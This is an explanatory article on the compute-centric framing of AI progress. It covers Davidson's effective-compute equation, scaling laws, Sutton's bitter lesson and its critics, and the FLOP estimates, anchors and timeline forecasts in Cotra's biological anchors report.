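# The compute-centric framing of AI progress: its parts, its measurements and the institutions built on it

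## What the compute-centric framing says and where it came from

The compute-centric framing treats progress in artificial intelligence as growth in one quantity, effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system multiplied by a measure of how well the training methods use it. Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, researchers at the foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the framing between 2020 and 2023 in reports on when AI might transform the world and how quickly. Forecasters, AI companies and legislators have since adopted parts of it.

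Its shortest statement is an equation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the world's largest training run as a product of three factors:

Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

### The three factors

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP per dollar measures how much calculation hardware delivers for its price. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reports that the V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If its owner runs it for three years at an average of a third of its top speed, it performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. Including the cost of electricity, buildings and staff would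 lower this figure. A developer who spends $1 million on such chips gets about 3 × 10²³ FLOP over the same three years.

Software is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. Davidson measures it relative to the methods of 2020, which count as 1. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the computation, software doubles, and each physical FLOP does as much as two did before.

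Some years later in this example, chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, training methods need half as many FLOP for the same result, and the developer spends $10 million instead of $1 million. The new run performs 6 × 10²⁴ actual FLOP, which amounts to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. This is 40 times the starting figure (2 × 2 × 10).

Forecasters usually do this sum in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A doubling is 0.3 of an order of magnitude and a tenfold rise is 1, so the example comes to 0.3 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.6, and 10 to the power 1.6 is about 40. The logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Hence factors that multiply have growth rates that add:

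Growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

The rule that growth rates add is exact for orders of magnitude per year and for continuously compounded rates, which Davidson uses. It is only approximate for ordinary annual percentages. If two factors each grow by 50% in a year, their product grows by 125% rather than 100%.

A slide deck on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives rough numbers for the decade before it. Spending on the largest training runs grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper compute added 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4, for a total of about 1, or a tenfold increase every year. Half of the growth came from spending more on chips, which has the most obvious limit of the three.

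### What training compute counts

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate of what this costs. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total, which is 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, another 4. So:

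Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is within about 2% of 5.76 × 10²³, the paper's estimate for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model whose compute Chinchilla was meant to match. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, an eighth too low. The rule omits part of the calculation, including a term that depends on how much text the model takes in at once, which Kaplan and colleagues dropped because it was small for the models they studied. These errors matter little when comparing training runs that differ by factors of ten.

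Which training the count includes can matter more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on a huge, varied body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance with selected examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Figures for training compute in older sources almost always cover only the final pre-training run. According to the report, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so the older figures leave out a growing part of what makes models better.

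### Scaling laws

The equation is useful only if someone knows how much extra compute improves a model. Scaling laws give part of the answer. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) from its size, its data or its compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that loss follows power laws, which means that multiplying an input by a given factor lowers the loss by the same fraction from any starting point. On their fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute, allocated optimally, lowers it by about 11%. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on loss.

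They also advised developers to put most new compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so roughly 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to a training setting that the earlier experiments had held fixed, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and saw more than four times as much text. It used the same compute as Gopher and beat it across a large range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have reproduced the equal-growth result.

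Chinchilla is also an example of what the framing counts as software. DeepMind got a better model by dividing the same FLOP differently between parameters and text, without needing better chips, a larger budget or a new kind of network. In Davidson's equation, the improvement appears as a rise in the software factor.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which is its average error over a large body of text. It doesn't directly indicate the loss at which a model could run a laboratory or replace an accountant, so anyone forecasting such capabilities has to get that link from another source.

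### From brain comparisons to a grantmaker's reports

The oldest proposed link between compute and AI progress is a comparison with the human brain. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, emphasised the date at which computer hardware would match the brain. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) shifted attention to the total computation used to train a single model. It estimated this for well-known systems from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown 7-fold. OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012. Better chips explained some of the faster growth after 2012, but the main cause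 was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training, found in 2022 that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was too short. It also found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the figure.

OpenAI's reason for choosing compute has lasted longer. It said that algorithms, data and compute drive AI progress, and that the first two are difficult to track while compute is "unusually quantifiable". This is an argument from convenience, and OpenAI acknowledged what it leaves out. An appendix lists important results that took little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. OpenAI estimated that this work took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the figure for a large translation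 system in the same analysis.

Open Philanthropy came to the subject with a practical problem. It was giving money to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and the right projects depended on how much time was left. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten, in *Biological Anchors*, put the foundation's wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in AI safety, so a bad forecast could have misdirected much of the field. Its researchers split the problem up:

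- Carlsmith's report of September 2020 asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a human brain does.
- Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, also from 2020, asked how much compute it would take to train an AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, and when a developer could afford it.
- Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what arrival date the record of other technologies would suggest to someone who set aside the technical details of AI.
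- A second report by Davidson in 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether AI could raise growth in rich economies from about 2% a year to ten times that.

Carlsmith's estimate fed directly into Cotra's. Davidson's two reports served more as outside checks on the dates and on whether the stakes were as large as the foundation supposed. None of them was an official forecast. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Open Philanthropy says that its staff often disagree and that it has no institutional view. Cotra released her work as a draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to share its charts separately from the report. It circulated anyway, and by 2022 a writer at Epoch AI thought it had probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, few of whom had read all of its 200-odd pages. In November 2025 the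 foundation announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Three claims

Using Davidson's equation means accepting that compute is the main input to AI progress. Scaling laws support this, as does a historical argument in Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report that many methods that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. OpenAI named data as a separate driver in 2018, but the equation has no term for it, and Davidson lists this omission among the framework's limitations. The equation does account for the amount of text, through the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, but not for its quality, even though *Chinchilla Scaling* cites later work in which better data changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

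The equation also requires that better methods act like more compute. Davidson makes a strong version of this assumption, in which some amount of compute, perhaps a vast one, would have been enough to train an AI with the full range of human cognitive skills using the ideas of 2020, and software progress "merely decreases" that amount. The value of every new idea can then be expressed in FLOP. The software factor could not represent an idea that made possible something no amount of training with 2020 methods could achieve.

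To get a date out of the equation, a forecaster needs both physical compute and software to grow predictably. The 3.4-month doubling was short-lived, which is a reason for caution, but the growth rates don't have to be constant as long as each factor responds predictably to money and effort. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* projects that as AI goes from automating a fifth of economic tasks to automating all of them, growth in spending will slow from 0.5 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, while the contribution of algorithms will double from 0.4 to 0.8 because AI speeds up the research.

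## The bitter lesson: why general methods with more computation tend to win

The belief that compute drives AI progress is older than the scaling laws for language models, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually win by a large margin. His argument rests on that history alone.

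### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of possible move sequences on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how strong players understand the game, and they took the result badly. They said brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and it was not how people played.

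Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put huge effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how a game is likely to end from a given position. A faster computer can play more of these games, so self-play benefits from more computation, as search does.

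In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the sounds that make up words) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which use statistics to infer the sequence of hidden states, such as phonemes, that most likely produced a recording. The hidden Markov models won, using much more computation. Deep learning has since used even less built-in knowledge, even more computation and far larger training sets.

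Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced these programs. Sutton grants that these networks keep a few built-in ideas, chiefly convolution, and his critics emphasized that exception.

Sutton's examples support different conclusions. He says learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so people had to supply its rules for judging a position. The program is therefore good evidence for search but weaker evidence against building in human knowledge.

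### Why built-in knowledge helps first and hinders later

In each case, Sutton finds that researchers first build what they know into a system, which helps at once and is satisfying to watch. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way. The breakthrough comes from people who take the opposite approach and put more computation into search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

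Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while research projects are short. If a dollar buys twice as much calculation every two years, a team with a three-year project sees its computing power grow less than threefold, so building in its own knowledge of the problem looks more effective. Over twenty years, computing power grows about 1,000-fold, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake the rest.

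Sutton acknowledges that a team could in principle both build in human knowledge and use more computation. But in practice, he says, working on one takes time from the other, and researchers become attached to their approach. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He also argues that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space, objects or other people, are too complex for anyone to write down, and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself.

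Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning* summarises a reply by Katherine Bailey, who questioned what the general methods had succeeded at. A task needs a precise score to serve as a measure of AI, and she suspected that having such a score almost guarantees that the task can be solved without anything people would call intelligence. She accepted that in speech and vision the score matches the goal. In chess it may not, if the goal was to learn how people think. Her objection matters to forecasters because there is no precise score for being "as consequential as the industrial revolution".

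### From a ranking to a forecast

Sutton ranks kinds of method, but he doesn't quantify how performance rises with compute, say how much compute any particular ability would need, or give any dates. His argument is consistent with human-level AI arriving in 2030 or in 2130.

Many people have nevertheless read more into the bitter lesson. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026), a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. The hard reading is a blunt version of what researchers call the scaling hypothesis, the informal belief that making existing methods bigger will deliver most of the progress AI still needs. Rogers doubts that many language researchers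 are seriously committed to the hard reading, but a weaker form is common in the leading laboratories. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) describes researchers there judging whether an idea is worth pursuing partly by asking if it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically improves with added computation.

Sutton rejects the hard reading. In 2026 he said on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*) that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. The compute-centric equation doesn't support the hard reading either, since software is one of its three factors.

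A forecaster who wants a date has to add premises to the bitter lesson. One is a smooth rate of return on compute, which Kaplan and colleagues' power laws provide, at least for loss. Another is how much compute would be enough. The forecaster also has to assume that developers will keep buying more.

Small changes in these premises move the date a long way. Suppose that the largest training run stands at 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and that 10³³ would be enough for the AI in question. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the wait is six years. If spending stops growing, the growth rates in the slide deck on Davidson's framework leave only 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from hardware and algorithms, and the wait is twelve years. With a target of 10³⁹ FLOP, the waits double to twelve and twenty-four years, and the bitter lesson is compatible with all four estimates.

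Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling price of computation, but in the deck's figures most of the recent growth in physical compute came from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing at that pace. The history he describes therefore gives less assurance about the next decade than it seems to. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the lesson an empirical observation about one stretch of 70 years that need not apply to the next 70.

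### The human design inside the winning systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. *A Better Lesson* argued that people had moved their ingenuity to a different part of the system and stopped counting it. Convolutional networks, the great success in labelling images, work because a person designed their front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. People also choose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, and they label the training images to specify what the system should learn.

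Brooks's best example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light, and had not learned it from tens of millions of images. Brooks thought that collecting and labelling enough images to fix this would build in knowledge just as much as programming colour constancy directly.

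Brooks's other objections concern resources. A network may need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful. Only very large companies can pay for the biggest training runs, which he considered unsustainable. A self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. Chips designed for particular networks save power but tie the hardware to today's solutions, and designing them takes more human analysis. He also reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty.

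The objections about cost were partly right. Companies have kept paying for larger runs, and calculation per dollar, which matters more to a buyer than calculation per chip, doubled about every three years according to the deck's figures. But Brooks was right that the approach depended on ever larger budgets, which Sutton's essay doesn't address.

Shimon Whiteson, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, extended the argument about hidden design in a Twitter thread that Dynamically Typed quotes. Convolutional networks depend on convolution, and LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text and speech, depend on recurrence, which carries information along the sequence. Whiteson counts both convolution and recurrence as human knowledge. He says researchers tried many ideas, threw away 99% of them and kept the 1% that worked, and that this 1% is as crucial to modern AI as the computation.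 Den Hengst (2019) added that narrow, practical projects produced the datasets and attracted the funding that general methods later relied on.

Sutton and Whiteson agree more than they first appear to. Sutton objects to building in knowledge of a domain, such as chess strategy or the shape of the vocal tract, but he wants people to design better ways of learning, and Whiteson's examples are ways of learning. The hard cases fall between the two. Convolution, for example, makes learning more efficient by assuming something about pictures.

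### What happened to convolution

A convolutional network slides a small grid of adjustable numbers, often three by three, across an image and applies the same numbers at every position. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are the most relevant to each other and that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in all of them. For a greyscale image 224 pixels on each side, a layer that linked every pixel to every point of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion numbers, whereas a three-by-three grid needs nine. Brooks therefore had good grounds for warning that learning these assumptions from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

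Researchers found a way to drop the assumptions that took less computation. The Vision Transformer of 2020 cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw on every other, so that training determines which patches are relevant to each other. In *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, Nottingham reports that it took the lead in image recognition once its developers trained it on more than 300 million images, and takes this as proof that scale can replace what designers used to build in.

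Sutton would have predicted this course of events, which began within two years of his essay. Brooks had picked convolution as the piece of human design that it made least sense for a network to drop. But Whiteson's account also holds, because people invented the transformer, and it is one of the rare ideas that worked. Convolution also remained in use. In speech recognition, the 2020 system wav2vec 2.0 replaced hand-designed sound features with learned ones, and Nottingham says a convolutional network learns them. A reader commented under Brooks's post that designers should build in constraints that exclude wrong solutions without excluding correct ones. Convolution did this well enough to be worth having until data became plentiful.

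The case exposes a difficulty for the compute-centric equation, which treats software as a single multiplier. Convolution substitutes for a great deal of computation when there are few training images, but with hundreds of millions, a network can learn the same regularities without it, as well as others that convolution would have kept it from learning. The value of convolution in FLOP therefore depends on the size of the training run, and a figure measured at one scale may mislead at another.

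### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton thinks large language models may be the next methods to be overtaken in the way the lesson describes, even though they look like its greatest success. In his interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation, but only up to the limits of the internet, and that they also build in large amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them. If they do, human knowledge will once again have helped for a while and then held back the people who relied on it.

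Two claims support this. First, text is finite, whereas a system that acts and observes the results can generate data indefinitely. Second, a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say, which Sutton distinguishes from learning what will happen. He thinks such a model has no goal, and so no standard for telling a good action from a bad one.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start from a language model and add learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and that seemed to have acquired the goal of solving the problem. Sutton replied that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the physical world has to be learned. He said that starting from human knowledge didn't have to fail but always had, and speculated that this was because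 people become locked into that approach.

There is less historical evidence on this point than Sutton suggests. The best precedent is the Go program AlphaZero, which learned without human games and was stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, which had used them. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy doubts this result generalises, since Go is a closed game with fixed rules. He does accept part of the criticism, agreeing that today's models are complicated, with human choices at every stage, and that nobody has a single clean algorithm that can be left to learn from the world. Developers have done roughly what Patel proposed, adding reinforcement learning to models that began by imitating text, and starting with imitation has not so far proved a dead end.

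Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, granted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that an architecture built on continual learning might be better. But he objected that critics say language models can never do X because they lack Y, and then disregard examples of models doing X and often having Y as well.

Rogers agrees with Sutton about the dependence on human data but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Simulation can produce unlimited data of uniform quality for chess or Go, but people have to write text, and even a model that generates synthetic text learned from human writing. She argues that when human knowledge is a large part of what a system is supposed to model, people have to contribute that knowledge no matter how much computation is available. Learning from the real world has its own drawback, since a company that trained its customer service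 chatbot on live customers would subject them to its errors.

Sutton also calls synthetic data a mistake because, he argues, any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His co-founder Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The interviewer countered that newer self-driving companies had succeeded by training largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it failed to match the road. The two men have a company to promote, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning but does not yet have a large system to show. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton said that his proposed design needs reliable continual learning, which the field still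 lacks. He also said it remains to be seen whether something else will supersede language models.

Sutton believes that computation wins in the long run, but he expects the present scaling trend to end because the data will run out. If he is right, someone who extrapolates a language model's scaling law will get the date wrong even though the bitter lesson holds.

The strongest counterargument is that imitation saves a lot of computation. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* accepts that babies and animals don't learn by imitating text, but points out that a system that discarded what evolution and culture have already discovered would have to work it all out again. On this view, human text holds the results of computation that others have already done, and a developer who gave it up would at first need far more FLOP to reach the same performance.

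## The biological anchors report: turning a date into a compute budget

Sutton never said how much computation any particular ability would need. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, takes the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and tries to estimate that amount. She focuses on a "transformative model", a single trained system whose many copies would together be at least as consequential as the industrial revolution. She first estimates how much computation it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, then turns to dates.

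### The brain's computing power

Cotra starts from Carlsmith's estimate of the FLOP per second that would match a brain, given the right software. His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect each other, and a signal passes through each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

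Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed, partly because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

Ten V100s, the chip Carlsmith used as an example, can perform up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is his central estimate for the brain. By that estimate, about $100,000 of hardware could have matched a brain's computing power in 2020, but nobody had a trained model worth running on it.

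Cotra also uses 10¹⁵ for the brain, but assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers tend to do worse than evolution. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

### The formula

Running a model costs far less than training it. For the cost of training, Cotra uses this formula:

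Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model F is the cost of processing three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. Her central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP.
- P is the number of parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴.
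- K and α determine how many training examples a model with P parameters needs. Cotra's values, about 1,700 and 0.8, come from learning theory and published experiments. With α at 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many examples.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one example. It measures how much the model has to experience before the training process can tell whether a small change made it better or worse.

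Cotra derives P from F. Ordinary networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they produce an output. To work at a human pace, a model would have to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly fighter pilots react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which makes P slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the brain.

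If one example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, it falls at the midpoint of what Cotra calls a medium horizon. Raising the parameter count, 3 × 10¹⁴, to the power 0.8 gives 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, about two per parameter. Each example takes 10¹⁶ × 32,000 = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the whole run takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra draws each input from a wide probability distribution rather than just multiplying central values. Her median for this case is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about seven times lower than the product of the central values. She uses 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as an optimistic price for 2020. At that price the run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, a few thousand times what the world economy produced that year.

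The number of examples is also uncertain, but less so. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and using that ratio here would raise the number of examples about ninefold.

Cotra also used the formula to explain why, in 2020, nobody had trained a network to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million, which was more than anyone would pay for such a skill. The missing ability was therefore no sign that the methods had reached a limit. But this explanation is hard to refute, because testing it would require spending that money.

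### How long one example lasts

The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota practised for 7,000 years of game time, whereas professionals in such games train for a few years. The language model GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers can write such a learning algorithm by hand, so the training process would have to find one, as evolution did. It may have taken a whole generation for natural selection to favour a change in the brain that made an animal a better learner, so a training example could last months or years.

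Developers may have ways around this. They can reward steps that ought to pay off later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. They can train models on short steps of reasoning and chain those steps together. Skills learned over short periods may also work well enough over longer ones. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

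A real training run would mix horizons, and Cotra shows that the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 80% of the examples last a second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years, the average is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer.

Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that events have ruled out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems now do tasks that take people hours and are still not generally intelligent. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely to be necessary, since people can split most projects into shorter tasks. But a system can do tasks much longer than the examples it was trained on. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next token, which has a horizon of about a second, and some of what they learned carries over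 to work lasting hours, as one would expect from Cotra's short-horizon case. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so the evidence doesn't settle the value of H.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and treats each range as a separate "neural network" anchor. Three more anchors use other biological quantities.

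| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
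| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Epoch AI gives 10³² and 10³⁷ for the short and long horizons. The three ranges are evenly spaced, so the values should be about 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, between Epoch AI's figures and Cotra's.

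The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity. The result, 10²⁴ FLOP, is only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra raises this estimate a thousandfold, partly because networks need far more examples than people and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language.

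Even then, the lifetime anchor implies a substantial chance that a model costing no more to train than AlphaStar, about $1 million, could have transformed the world. Cotra reasons that if so little money were enough, some company would already have done it. She therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduces the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removes about 30% of the anchor's distribution and moves its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

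For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain-based value of F but uses only 750 million parameters. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. She is sceptical because, if they could, the model that learns video games would have cost less than $3 million and somebody would probably have built it.

The evolution anchor starts with the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, a forum post, objects that this leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. One reply is that developers might not need a detailed physical world and could instead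 train an AI on fairly simple games for a very long time. Cotra acknowledges other possible omissions, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA. She also sees ways to do better than evolution, including smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, and assumes that these roughly offset the omissions.

Cotra sets the weights partly by starting with the anchor that requires the most computation and working down. She gives a 90% chance that the computation performed over the course of evolution, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than animal brains performed in a single second of evolution, yet its abilities far exceed a primitive jellyfish's. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less computation, would be enough, though she can see how someone might say a third. If none of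 the anchors is enough, she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

The strangest anchors have little effect on the forecast's median. The three anchors that require the least compute carry 35% of the weight, and the three possibilities that require the most carry another 35%, so the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander says that removing all the others would barely change the result.

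### When a developer could afford it

The 2020 price of the medium-horizon run was absurd, so the forecast depends on how quickly three things bring it within reach. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumes the following:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, which would take 50 years.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She bases the limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
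- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

Combining these rates with the weighted anchors gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her conservative settings give a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040.

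Cotra had a measurement of algorithmic progress from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative models, a halving every two to three years, because researchers had been able to work directly on the ImageNet score. Nobody can do this for a transformative model before one exists, so progress has to carry over from narrower tasks. It may also have to come separately in vision, language and the control of movement. Over ten years, the ImageNet rate cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 180, and Cotra's rate cuts it by a factor of 10 to 32.

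In a passage that Alexander quotes at length, Cotra says she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She expected many readers to change her estimate.

### What a wrong growth rate does to the date

The growth rate of effective compute turned out to be the number that most needed changing. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold a year and compares it with the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's later data. If the best training run falls ten orders of magnitude short of the target, growth of 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude) closes the gap in 18 years. Growth of 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) closes it in about ten.

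Alexander's comparison comes from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a review of Davidson's later model of takeoff speed. The review gives a wider gap than Alexander does, with growth of 2.5-fold a year in the original model and about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Those rates give 25 years and nine years respectively. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.4-fold and 2.6-fold a year, so Crox's figure of 2.5 describes her report better than Alexander's figure does.

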